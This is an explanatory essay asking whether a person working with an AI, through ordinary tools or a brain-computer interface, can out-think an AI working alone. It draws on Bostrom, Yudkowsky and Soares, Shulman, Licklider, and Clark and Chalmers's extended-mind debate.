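# Can a human-AI hybrid out-think an unconstrained AI?

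## What is being compared

A human-AI hybrid is a living person and an AI working on a problem as one system. People who fear that AI will leave humanity behind have proposed hybrids as a way to keep up, ranging from a person with a laptop to a person with electrodes in the cortex. The usual objection is that a brain is a slow, small component, so an AI that has to route its thinking through one will lose to an AI that doesn't.

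In June 2026 an OpenAI employee who posts as roon raised that objection by asking what a "low tech meat brain" would be doing amid all the fast machinery. The implied answer is presumably "not much". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *read the roon*, describes roon as a member of the company's technical staff and one of the few opponents worth arguing with about the development of AI and its dangers.

The worry is older than today's AI. In 2004 the writer Bruce Sterling remarked of Japanese plans for walking wheelchairs and mobile arms to help the elderly that the gadgets might be extremely clever, but "the CPU is a human being", and a frail one. (A CPU, or central processing unit, carries out a computer's instructions.) The philosopher Andy Clark quoted the remark to reject it. Clark argued that it treats people as "locked-in agents" with fixed abilities, when human minds and bodies can restructure themselves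 around new equipment until it is literally part of them.

Sterling and roon both describe a hybrid in which everything has to pass through the person. But the person could instead set the goal and leave, check one step in a thousand, or supply a fact that no machine has on file. So roon's question is worth taking literally as well as rhetorically, because whether a hybrid can out-think an unconstrained AI depends a good deal on what the brain would be doing.

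### The hybrid and its rival

Most hybrids today are loose hybrids, in which the person and the AI communicate through ordinary senses and actions such as reading, speech and typing. An accountant and a chatbot discussing a tax question form a loose hybrid. A tight hybrid connects the person and the AI directly through a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads from or writes to the nervous system. AISafety.info's *What are brain-computer interfaces?* gives working examples of BCIs, including the cochlear implant, which restores hearing to deaf people, and an artificial hand that its owner moves by thought.

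*The Man Who Controls Computers With His Mind*, a news feature from some years ago, follows a volunteer named DeGray who has electrodes in his cortex. Over nearly 400 sessions totaling more than 1,800 hours, using only his thoughts, he played a video game, worked a robotic limb, sent texts and emails, shopped on Amazon and flew a simulated drone.

A BCI alone does not make a hybrid. Someone with a cochlear implant hears better, but no AI is working on a problem with them. "Tight" refers only to the kind of link, however much information it carries. If DeGray used his implant to write to a chatbot, the pair would be a tight hybrid, but they might well exchange less information per minute than a fast typist and the same chatbot. The definition should leave open whether a direct link could ever carry much more than eyes and fingers, because that is a question for evidence.

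The hybrid is compared with an unconstrained AI, meaning one that never has to wait for a person, be understood by one or get one's approval while it works. Its computing power and time are still finite, and a person may well have given it the problem. An AI that must set out each step so that an auditor could follow it is constrained, even if no auditor ever looks, because the requirement limits which steps it can take.

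The unconstrained AI in this comparison is much more capable than the chatbots of 2023. As of late 2026, AI agents, working alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI labs, do a growing share of the research there, and have solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

### Bits, throughput and latency

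Much of the case against hybrids concerns the link between person and machine, and three terms from engineering describe it.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, as with a coin toss. A choice among *N* equally likely options carries log₂ *N* bits, so the suit of a card drawn from a 52-card pack carries two bits and the exact card carries about 5.7.

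Throughput is information handled per second. For a person, it counts only the choices that affect the task. Suppose someone reads out a ten-digit phone number in five seconds. Each digit is a choice among ten, or about 3.3 bits, so the number carries about 33 bits and the person's throughput is between six and seven bits per second. A standard digital phone line uses 64,000 bits per second to carry the voice, but nearly all of those bits encode pitch, accent and background noise, which don't affect the number.

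The figure depends heavily on that rule. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the traffic out of the human retina at nearly 10 million bits per second, while one estimate of what people manage by the stricter count is about 10 bits per second. The two figures are compatible because the first measures a raw signal and the second measures choices. But someone who quotes the first to show that people are well connected will talk past someone who quotes the second to show that they are not.

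Latency is the delay between a question and its answer, regardless of how much information the answer contains. If you text a sleeping friend to ask whether they are coming on Saturday, the reply may be a single bit that takes eight hours to arrive, and a faster phone network would not help.

A hybrid can be limited by throughput or by delay, and the two need different fixes. Imagine an AI that stops once an hour to ask its human partner whether to go on. The answer is one bit, so throughput isn't a problem. But if the partner takes ten minutes to read the plan and decide, the AI sits idle for ten minutes. An implant that transmitted the decision the instant it formed would save only the half-second of the keypress.

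### Three senses of "out-think"

One thinker can out-think another by reaching the same answer sooner or by doing better at a given task, such as getting more diagnoses right out of the same hundred cases. It can also solve problems that the other would not solve at all. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, compares this to baking, where a better baker may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones.

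Bostrom defines superintelligence as intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general fields, and he sorts it into forms that roughly match the senses of "out-think". A speed superintelligence out-thinks people only in the first sense, because it can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. His example is a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to think as that brain does. Run at ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

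A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom gives the example of chimpanzees, which fail at long-term planning because they lack the brain architecture for it. More time would not fix this, and a larger troop would not do much better. A mind as far beyond humans as humans are beyond chimpanzees would out-think humans in this third sense.

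Bostrom defines the remaining form, collective superintelligence, as a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general fields, vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system. It does best on problems that split into parts which different members can solve and check separately. But *Superintelligence 5* points out that this looks more like a means than a separate way of being clever, since a group is useful because it works faster or better. The same notes give an example in which a group helps little. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one.

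The collective form still matters here because a hybrid is a very small, lopsided collective. Its members have different strengths, and it loses some efficiency whenever they communicate. It therefore seems suited to the second sense of "out-think", doing better at a given task, when the task can be divided between what the person does well and what the machine does well. Bostrom also allows that a collective that became integrated enough might turn into a single mind, and so into a quality superintelligence. Some such hope must lie behind the tight hybrid if it is to be more than a faster interface.

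In the first sense, speed, the hybrid starts at a disadvantage, at least on any step the person has to take, because a living brain cannot speed up to match the machine. Steps that bypass the person can run as fast as the machine allows. Speed also affects the other senses when there is a deadline, because a thinker that makes a hundred attempts while its rival makes one may end up with the better answer even if each attempt is worse.

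The third sense, "able to solve what the other cannot", needs its own limit. Bostrom distinguishes an intelligence's direct reach, which is what it can do as it stands, from its indirect reach, which includes whatever it could do by first building something more intelligent. Given enough time, any form of superintelligence could build the others, so they all have the same indirect reach. Ordinary humanity has it too, assuming it will some day build a superintelligence. The third sense is therefore useful only for comparing direct reach, meaning whether particular thinkers can solve a particular problem in a set amount of time.

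### Two contests

The title question also doesn't specify which AI the hybrid is compared with. It could be the same AI that the hybrid contains, working without the person but with the same computing power and time. That comparison measures what the person adds. It could also be the strongest AI anyone has built, which would test whether people who join themselves to machines can keep up with AI working alone.

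Suppose an engineering firm has an AI that solves 60 out of 100 hard design problems in a week by itself. Working with one of the firm's engineers, and given the same time and computers, it solves 66. A laboratory's newer AI solves 80 without an engineer. The engineer helps the firm's AI solve six more problems, but the hybrid still solves 14 fewer than the newer AI.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose the engineer moves across town to work with the newer AI, and the pair solves 76 problems, four fewer than that AI solves alone, because the engineer sometimes overrules it when it is right. The pair still easily beats the firm's old AI, so anyone who saw only that result might wrongly credit the partnership.

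In the second half of the example, the hybrid contains the strongest AI there is, so the two contests are the same. They differ only when something prevents the hybrid from using the strongest AI. The barrier may be commercial, as when a laboratory has not released its model, or technical, if the AI works so fast or so strangely that a person cannot take part. A critic who believes the technical barrier is permanent has a much stronger claim than one who has noticed the commercial barrier.

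People easily confuse these questions. In the comments on *SRG 4*, the reading-group notes on Bostrom's treatment of BCIs, one participant argued that a team of humans with better and better AI "has no upper limit to intelligence". Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The reply was that human and AI together would still beat AI alone, because an AI alone would have large gaps in its abilities. The first claim could be true even if the people contributed nothing, since the team improves whenever its AI does. Only the last claim is about the like-for-like comparison, and it depends on an assumption about gaps in AI's abilities that must be rechecked with each new generation of systems.

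Bostrom's own best-known verdict compares machines with enhanced humans rather than with hybrids. In The Conversation, he denied that improving human cognition would let people "keep up with the machines", arguing that the ultimate limits of information processing in a machine far exceed those of any biological cortex, however enhanced. He had genetic engineering and better institutions in mind. A hybrid also includes a machine, so the limits of the cortex constrain it only to the extent that its thinking has to go through the cortex, which depends on what the person is doing.

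The like-for-like comparison is also easy to make unfair by accident. If the hybrid takes a day because the person wants to sleep on the problem, the AI alone must also get a day, with use of the computers throughout. It must also be free to work in whatever way suits it, without stopping for approvals that no one is there to give. This is why the hybrid should be compared with an unconstrained AI.

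A recent episode in mathematics resembles the second contest and shows how hard it is to get a clear result. In autumn 2026, the forum user anaguma shared an account by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University in *anaguma's Shortform*. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, had spent a year on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, using the AI systems Claude and Codex. They had already released computer-checked proofs of related results when OpenAI researchers told Buckmaster that an internal model had produced a proof that solutions can break down in finite time for fluids under a smooth external force. A loose hybrid had apparently lost to a stronger AI that it could not use. But Buckmaster was worried that OpenAI might have trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions, which included their drafts. If so, the winning model had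 human help. The first contest would have required giving Claude and Codex the same year on the same problem without the two mathematicians, and the account mentions no such trial.

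## The case that a brain in a skull holds the hybrid back

Several people building advanced AI are also betting on brain implants. *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk plans to increase production of his company Neuralink's brain chips in 2026, partly so that humans can keep pace with superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to delay having children until such chips can augment their intelligence. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI explained its stake in a brain-computer interface (BCI) laboratory by predicting that BCIs would give anyone a natural way to interact with AI.

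Musk's and Wang's plans assume that an implant would make a person much more capable. Bostrom attacked that assumption in 2014.

### A prosthesis for the whole brain

Bostrom makes his argument in the second chapter of *Superintelligence*, where he considers implants as a possible route to superintelligence. He describes the hope that an implant could give a person the strengths of a digital computer, such as perfect recall, fast and accurate arithmetic and high-speed data transmission, and that the resulting hybrid would radically outperform an unaugmented brain.

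Bostrom's first objection is that implanted electrodes can cause infections and bleeding, slip out of place, or impair thinking. He cites a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants showed losses in verbal fluency, selective attention, color naming and verbal memory compared with controls. Someone with a severe disability might reasonably accept such risks, but Bostrom thinks a healthy person would gain too little to justify them, because they can already get most of the benefits by using their eyes and hands on a computer outside the body.

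An interviewee in the University of Pennsylvania's *What are the main challenges in connecting brains to devices?* makes a similar point about Cerebro, the machine in the X-Men comics that amplifies Professor X's psychic powers so that he can find other mutants. To search the world, the interviewee would simply tell a computer what to look for.

Safer surgery would weaken the medical objection, but it wouldn't answer another objection from Bostrom. He argues that even an easy way to send more data into the brain would do little to speed up thinking and learning, because the brain would still have to make sense of the data. The retina sends millions of bits per second to a visual cortex that is highly adapted to extracting meaning from them. To benefit from a faster feed, a person would need a similar upgrade to all the neural machinery that interprets the data, which Bostrom says includes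 almost all of the brain.

If an implant put a Hungarian physics textbook into the memory of someone who knows neither Hungarian nor physics, that person would have the text but wouldn't understand it. To use it, they would also need the language, the mathematics and some practice at solving problems. An implant that supplied all of those would be doing most of the thinking itself.

People would then need a "whole brain prosthesis", which Bostrom calls "just another way of saying artificial general intelligence" (AGI), an AI with the general mental abilities of a human. But anyone who had such an AI could skip the neurosurgery, since the computer could just as well be outside the skull.

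Bostrom says that extra information flowing into the brain would do little good, and that people are unlikely to use implants widely as enhancements "any time soon". This is more careful than saying that the eye already delivers more than we can digest. *SRG 4* summarizes his conclusion as "BCIs seem unlikely to produce superintelligence". He is comparing an implant with ordinary use of a computer, or a tight hybrid with a loose one. If he is right, an implant improves a hybrid very little. He doesn't address in this passage whether either hybrid does better than its own AI alone.

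Even if we accept its premises, the argument has two gaps. It deals mostly with information going into the brain, but people send out far less by speaking and typing than they take in through their eyes, so faster output might help even if faster input would not. It also skips the cases between upgrading the input alone, which is pointless, and upgrading almost everything, which is AI. One such case is an implant that improves memory and leaves the rest of the brain alone. Bostrom would presumably answer that a notebook does the same job without surgery. That seems right for phone numbers but less so for skills like playing the violin, which a person can't do just by consulting a notebook.

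### Cyborg horses and the Model T

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a halt to AI research and development in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, their answer to the question "Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?" begins with "No."

Yudkowsky and Soares, like Bostrom, point out that screens already pump the internet into people's brains. To beat a screen, an implant would have to connect in just the right way with the person's thoughts, implicit beliefs and existing skills, not just dump data somewhere in the brain. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, scientists are still far from decoding the "data format" in which brains hold thoughts, beliefs and experiences.

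Brains may not all store information in the same format. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom thinks downloading directly from one brain to another is infeasible because each brain represents concepts in its own way. An engineer who worked out how one violinist's brain stores a concerto might have to start again with the next violinist.

Yudkowsky and Soares think output is hard to improve too, because keyboards, mice, joysticks and steering wheels are already very good. Some implants let paralyzed people type and use a mouse. Yudkowsky and Soares call these implants wonderful, but not very far along the path to competing with even a weak superintelligence.

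Their best-known comparison is with horses. They write that augmented humans would be no more competitive with a superintelligence than a cyborg horse made with 1908 technology would have been with the Model T. They grant that a cyborg horse could in principle keep pace with the fastest racecar, but argue that engineers would not get such a horse before they got racecars, or at around the same time, even if they had started work on it two to twenty years before the first mass-market car was built. Augmentation, they say, is a much more constrained way of producing intelligence than AI is. Someone redesigning a horse has to keep it alive, so they can't simply discard parts that don't work, as a car designer can.

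The comparison to a horse with pistons in its legs suits a tight hybrid better than a loose one, such as a person with a chatbot. In a loose hybrid, the AI can work at its own speed, so the question is whether the person improves the result or only hinders the AI.

Work on enhancing people could also speed up AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that partly understanding the brain's data formats might inspire AI researchers before biologists could finish their work. Bostrom, in The Conversation, expected human enhancement to make machines overtake people sooner, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He still favored enhancement because he thought a more competent humanity would handle the transition better.

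Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI could outdo a hybrid regardless of which comes first. Even if implants let a person download experiences and control ten computers at once by thought, an AI might do the same thing ten thousand times faster while controlling a million computers. The numbers are only illustrative, but the argument holds for any gain that consists of more data or more machines to command, because software can exploit those at a scale that a person can't. It is weaker when the person supplies something that the AI doesn't have at all.

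### From useful to unnecessary

In 2017, after Musk had suggested that people might avoid becoming irrelevant by merging with machines, an article in The Conversation asked what the human brain would contribute. It conceded that the person could fill in gaps at first. For example, an airport security officer might have an implant that scans thousands of faces a day and flags possible threats. With the image-recognition systems of the time, changing a picture of a person by less than 1 percent could make the system classify it as a bicycle. A terrorist might exploit that to get past the machine, but a human officer might not be fooled. People could also check that the machine's decisions were ethical.

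Both jobs get harder as the machine improves. An officer can't easily check a conclusion that rests on more data than any brain can take in, and the article predicted that machines would soon make medical decisions no human team could understand. The machine must also work out which of the officer's thoughts to act on and which are passing fancies or unconscious biases. The article suggested that eventually "there may be less reason to include humans in the loop at all".

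That is a claim that the person will become unnecessary, not that they will become a hindrance. A passenger who does nothing is unnecessary, but only slows the car down if they ask the driver to stop. To show that the hybrid does worse than its AI alone, a skeptic also has to show that including the person has some disadvantage.

The researcher Carl Shulman (2023), in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, argues that the bottleneck for a human-AI hybrid is human thinking speed rather than communication bandwidth. If that is right, even with a perfect implant the machine would have to wait while the person thought. Shulman estimates that the cognitive enhancements on offer would let people keep up with AGI for a few weeks or months at most. AI would keep improving rapidly while brains stayed much the same, so a human-AI cyborg would soon be "basically" an AI system.

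### Five premises

None of these writers sets out the whole case as a single argument, but their points fit together as five premises:

1. The brain's capacity is nearly fixed.
2. Little can pass in or out of it.
3. The person adds nothing that the machine lacks.
4. Waiting for the person is costly.
5. Machines improve faster than brains or interfaces do.

The brain's capacity is nearly fixed only if no training, drug or implant will make a living adult think far faster or hold far more in mind. Shulman gives a biological reason to expect this: much of the variation in human cognitive ability arises during early brain development. The physics of neurons may provide other reasons. But a fixed brain alone is no argument against hybrids, because the machine half can keep growing.

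The premise that little information can pass in or out of the brain must hold for future implants as well as for fingers and eyes, and "little" must mean little compared with what the task demands. In Bostrom's version the limit is mainly comprehension, so this premise depends on the first one. If the brain could digest more, a faster link would be worth having. Measurements of how much people can take in and send out will therefore matter a good deal. But even a very low rate would do no harm when the message is short. For example, the few words "She's allergic to penicillin" can change a patient's whole treatment.

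The third premise is the most demanding, because it covers every kind of contribution a person might make. It fails if the person has a skill that the AI lacks or knows something that the AI can't find out. An AI planning someone's retirement can't work out by reasoning alone whether they would rather live near the sea or near their grandchildren. A skeptic could fairly reply that answering such a question is supplying data rather than thinking. That reply works well for a mathematics contest but less well when much of the task is finding out what the client wants. The premise can also fail when the AI is better than the person at everything, since a weaker partner might still catch some of its mistakes.

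Waiting for the human puts the hybrid at a disadvantage only if the AI has to stop, has nothing else useful to do in the meantime, and is working to some sort of deadline. In simple cases, the exact slowdown follows from Amdahl's law, which describes how much the slow part of a job limits the speed of the whole.

The fifth premise is that machines improve faster than brains and interfaces do. Many skeptics expect AI to improve extremely fast once it can help to improve itself. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this expectation rests on implausible growth assumptions, and that neither Bostrom nor the philosopher David Chalmers has defended it successfully. If Thorstad is right, Shulman's weeks or months might become years. But the premise doesn't require growth that fast, and AI has easily outpaced both brains and interfaces since 2022.

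The conclusions that people draw from this case need different premises.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| A direct link would improve little on eyes and fingers | 1 and 2 |
| The hybrid does no better than its own AI alone | 3 |
| The hybrid does worse than its own AI alone | 3 and 4 |
| Implants will come too late to help people keep up | 5, with AI reaching superintelligence first |
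| No hybrid will ever do better than its own AI alone | 3, permanently |

The third row requires only a weaker claim than the third premise. Even if the person adds something, the hybrid still loses whenever waiting for the person sets it back more than their contribution helps.

Faster progress in AI hurts the hybrid only indirectly, since the hybrid's own AI improves too. Each new generation of AI may close some of the gaps that the person had been filling, while the person's brain barely changes. That is a reason to expect that the person will eventually have nothing to add, but it doesn't establish when that will happen or whether every gap will close.

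The fourth premise, about the time lost to waiting, fails if the hybrid consults its human member only rarely. Suppose the earlier AI, which stopped every hour for a ten-minute answer, has a week (168 hours) of computing to do. The stops make the job 28 hours longer, an increase of one-sixth. If it stops only once in the week, the job takes ten minutes longer, an increase of about 0.1 percent. The narrowness of the link also matters little in that case, as long as the answer is short.

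However, the faster the AI works, the less often it can consult the person without slowing down much. If a newer AI can do the same week's work in an hour, a single ten-minute question again adds one-sixth to the time. The hybrid can avoid this delay by asking still fewer questions, or by letting the AI keep working while the person thinks. But a person who answers one question a month has to give very good answers to make a difference, so the skeptic's case then depends almost entirely on the third premise.

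### Too late, or never

The claim that hybrids will arrive too late is a forecast about dates. Jed McCaleb, who wants people to upgrade themselves with BCIs or similar technology, made such a forecast in a 2023 post, *We have to Upgrade*. He guessed that AGI would arrive in three or four years and that people would lose control of AI two or three years later, about six years from the time of writing, while upgrading was about 15 years away. He put large error bars on these numbers and concluded that people needed to speed up work on upgrading and delay the loss of control.

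Some of his readers thought 15 years was far too optimistic. One commenter on *We have to Upgrade* replied that even if researchers already had prototypes that made chimpanzees much smarter, adapting and testing them for humans would probably take 15 years, and that no such prototypes existed. Another, who had left a neuroscience doctorate to work on AI, had come to expect substantial enhancement in 50 to 75 years.

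Like these forecasts, the horse comparison supports only the claim that the hybrid would arrive too late. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a fast enough cyborg horse is possible, so the comparison shows at most that the car would get there first, not that such a horse would lose. Even that depends on how fast AI develops. They compare augmentation with "unrestrained AI progress", and a long enough halt, which they want, would give human augmentation time to catch up with today's machines. They support augmentation in the meantime because they hope smarter people could help humanity find a way out. Shulman similarly thinks the benefit of enhancement would have to come mainly from better early decisions, such as successfully aligning the first AGI (getting it to pursue the goals people intend), rather than from staying competitive.

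Loose hybrids already exist, so they can't arrive too late, but AI can surpass them. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* recommended the idea of "cyborg periods", in which each field of work goes through three stages. At first people outperform AI, then a person with an AI outperforms the AI alone, and finally the AI alone performs best. If that is right, hybrids may be ahead in one field and already surpassed in another in the same year, so generalizing from a single field can give the wrong answer about the rest.

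The claim that hybrids could never win needs a different kind of support. One attempt is the argument from scale, since the AI can benefit more from any shared gain however late the implants arrive. Another is Bostrom's remark about the ultimate limits of machines and brains. Chalmers reaches a similar view in *Mind Uploading* (2014), writing that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely", perhaps by replacing the brain piece by piece or by copying it into a computer. Someone who had finished either process would no longer be the living person in a hybrid.

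Chalmers's claim, which he hedges with "probably" and "in the long run", is about matching the machine. A person can improve a hybrid's result without matching the machine, as long as they contribute more than the hybrid loses by waiting for them. That could be true even if the machine were a million times faster than a brain.

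## The case that a person can be part of a larger intelligence

Defenders of hybrids argue that a person can be part of something more intelligent than a brain, though few of them think a living brain could match a computer for speed. They have at least four arrangements in mind, and someone could accept any one of these and reject the rest. Some want a partnership in which people and machines do different jobs. Some philosophers hold that a tool can literally be part of its user's mind. Several technology founders want a wider link between brain and machine. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people involved in each step of an AI's thinking.

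### Partners with different jobs

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (J. C. R. Licklider, 1960) takes the fig tree as a model. Only one species of insect pollinates the tree, and the insect's larva feeds inside the tree's ovary, so each depends on the other. Licklider hoped that human brains and computers would soon be coupled very tightly, and that together they would think "as no human brain has ever thought".

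The hope came partly from a record Licklider kept of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 percent of the time he supposedly spent thinking went on getting into a position to think, mostly by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. Once, he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise the same way, so he spent several hours calculating to make the results comparable, and then a few seconds seeing the answer.

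Licklider therefore wanted computers to do the work that took hours and leave people the parts that took seconds. People would set goals, suggest hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. People would also deal with situations so unlikely that no programmer had provided for them. Each is rare, but there are so many that one turns up fairly often.

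If a computer did the clerical 85 percent instantly, a hundred hours of Licklider's work would take 15. That is a large gain, even allowing for a sample of one, but it is a gain over Licklider working alone. In the paper's summary, he likewise predicts only that the partnership will do much better than "man alone". A comparison with the machine alone depends on whether it needs a person for the remaining 15 hours. In 1960 it clearly did, because a computer could solve only problems that someone had fully worked out in advance, and it stopped when something unforeseen came up. Today's AI agents suggest hypotheses, choose which tests to run and recover from many surprises, so a person has to contribute more than the basic ability to do those things.

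Licklider avoided an argument with AI enthusiasts by "conceding dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". He expected a "fairly long interim" before then, in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances. A study group working on Air Force problems had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though Licklider added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

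The paper also describes how a partnership can decay. In some large control systems of the 1950s, the human operators mainly did whatever the engineers had failed to automate. Licklider refused to call these systems symbiotic because the people were there "more to help than to be helped". A programmer who spends the day clicking "approve" for a coding agent may be in a similar position.

More recent writers have been less willing to call the arrangement temporary. In 2025, *GPT is all you need* proposed a "Hybrid AGI", a general intelligence made up of people and AI agents working together continuously, with human minds as "irreplaceable components". The people would contribute intuition, ethical reasoning and awareness of context. This contradicts the skeptic's premise that the person adds nothing the machine lacks. The proposal works only if the machine lacks some ability and the person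 can supply it with a net benefit. For people to be irreplaceable, the machine must also continue to lack that ability, and AI companies are working hard on intuition and context.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The extended mind* that a mind sometimes extends beyond the skull. They indicated in a footnote that Clark believed this more strongly than Chalmers did.

One of Clark and Chalmers's examples is the video game Tetris, in which the player turns falling shapes to fit them into gaps. The researchers David Kirsh and Paul Maglio estimated that turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head, but only about 100 on the screen, plus about 200 to select the button. They found that players often press the button to discover whether a shape will fit, and not just to move it into place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant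 that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would presumably count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. If so, the button's work would seem to count too.

Their general rule, which philosophers call the parity principle, is that a process outside someone's head that helps with a mental task should count as part of their thinking if we would count it without hesitation had it happened inside their head.

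The best-known application concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address, and goes too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

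They don't extend this to every piece of paper. Otto's case is a clear one because he

- consults the notebook almost whenever it is relevant,
- can get at the information easily,
- automatically accepts what he finds there, and
- consciously accepted the information at some earlier time.

They regard the last condition as debatable, since people may pick up some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

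### A pencil that thinks

Adams and Aizawa begin their objection in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* by joking that if Clark were asked why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, he would answer, "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", the mistake of assuming that whatever interacts closely enough with a thinker must be part of the thinker. A nerve that makes a muscle contract, for example, is coupled to the muscle without being part of it.

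Adams and Aizawa want a "mark of the cognitive", meaning a theory of what makes a process count as thinking. They admit that psychology has no established theory of this, but they propose that thinking must involve states whose meaning doesn't depend on anyone's agreement. A stop sign and the words in Otto's notebook have their meanings by social convention. On Adams and Aizawa's view, a thought about a tree gets its meaning in some other way.

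Clark's answer to the joke, quoted in the blog post *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), was that it is "almost unintelligible" to ask whether a pencil or a neuron is cognitive by itself. No single neuron in the mathematician's head thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either, yet the neurons are part of a system that does. The abstract of Clark's fuller reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, attributes much of the dispute to "mutual failures of communication".

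Clark also challenged the point about meaning. Someone might picture two overlapping circles to work out which things belong to both of two groups. The overlap has its meaning by convention, but picturing it is surely thinking. Adams and Aizawa replied that convention gives meaning to circles on paper, and that a mental image of them could get its meaning differently. Nobody could picture a car before someone invented cars, but the mental picture still doesn't get its meaning by convention.

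Clark's reply addresses the pencil but not the nerve or the muscle. Some couplings make a larger whole and others don't, so anyone who says that a person and an AI form one mind still has to explain why their coupling is the right kind. Clark and Chalmers propose testing whether the outside part plays the same role as an inside part would. The underlying disagreement is about whether playing the same role is enough.

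AI has weakened one of the objectors' arguments. Adams and Aizawa argued that brains can handle language and recognize faces in varied conditions, while DVD players, phones and personal computers can't, because the devices process information on different principles. Today's machines can do both. They may still work on different principles from the brain, but inability to do these tasks is no longer evidence of that. A machine that handles language, unlike a notebook, might also be a second thinker rather than part of the first. Clark and Chalmers allow for both, suggesting that one partner in an unusually interdependent couple may serve as part of the other's memory.

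### Whose thinking, and how good

Clark expects AI to fit the theory. In an interview quoted by Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, he predicts that we will "routinely extend our minds using various forms of more personalized A.I." New Scientist reports a related worry that people who think with the help of online services become vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks.

A chatbot meets some of Otto's conditions better than others. It may be as constantly available as his notebook and nearly as easy to consult. But the user hasn't already accepted its answer to a new question, and sensible users don't accept everything it produces. Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of these conditions, unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting.

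The condition about trust makes it harder to use the extended mind as an argument for hybrids. A person who accepts an AI's answers without checking them comes closest to making the AI part of their mind, but also adds the least to the answers. Someone who checks each answer may improve the result, but treats the AI more like a colleague than like a memory. Uncritical trust is also risky. New Scientist describes a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers typed out a list of words to help remember them. When a word they hadn't typed appeared in the list, they were highly confident that it had been there all along.

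If an AI did become part of someone's mind, its thinking would be theirs, but it would not necessarily be good. Clark and Chalmers imagine Twin Otto, who is just like Otto except that he once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. They conclude that Twin Otto believes the museum is on 51st Street, so the notebook is part of his mind even though it sends him to the wrong place.

"The Extended Mind" also allows for slow connections. It imagines that Inga has a friend, Lucy, whose memory is poorly linked to the rest of her thinking. Lucy may take longer to recall the museum's address, but she still believes it. By the same reasoning, a narrow link between a person and an AI needn't stop them from forming one mind. The link would still be narrow, though, and could limit how well they perform, just as Lucy might well lose a quiz against Inga.

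A Tetris player needs about 300 milliseconds to rotate a piece with the button and about 1,000 to rotate it mentally, so extending the mind can make it faster. But choosing the button takes the player 200 of those 300 milliseconds, and a program playing alone would not need that time.

Clark and Chalmers observe that removing the outside part of a coupled system makes it perform worse, just as removing part of the brain would. The like-for-like comparison instead removes the person and keeps the machine. A hybrid that does worse without its machine may still include a person the machine doesn't need. Without his notebook, Otto can't find the museum, but a delivery robot with the notebook's contents in its memory could find it without him.

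Later work on the extended mind is more relevant to performance because it puts less weight on outside parts that resemble inside ones. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes Robert Wilson and Clark on hybrid processes whose inner and outer contributions are "highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated and complementary". This is close to Licklider's idea. Such differences can lead to complementarity, in which a team does better than its best member would alone, but they don't guarantee it.

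### A wider link

Musk's argument for implants starts with the layers of the brain. In Inverse's *Elon Musk says Neuralink could bring A.I. superintelligence to the brain*, he describes a limbic system that drives people's impulses and a cortex that supplies intelligence and tries to control those impulses. He says nobody wants to lose either one. He suggests adding "a tertiary layer where digital superintelligence lies", which would be far more intelligent than the cortex but coexist peacefully with it.

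Musk thinks the main obstacle is how slowly people communicate. Musk Wiki's *Human–AI symbiosis*, a page on an unofficial fan site, collects his remarks on this from interviews in 2016 and 2024. In the 2024 interview, he estimates that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a day. He says that for an AI communicating at terabits (trillions of bits) per second, dealing with a person would be "like talking to a tree". He argues that a much higher output rate would help align AI with "collective human will".

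An average over a whole day understates how fast people can express themselves, since it includes the hours when they are asleep or have nothing to say. A better version of Musk's point would use the rate when they are trying to communicate. Even then, a faster link helps only if people have more to send. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister doubt that they do, because they think the brain itself sets the limit.

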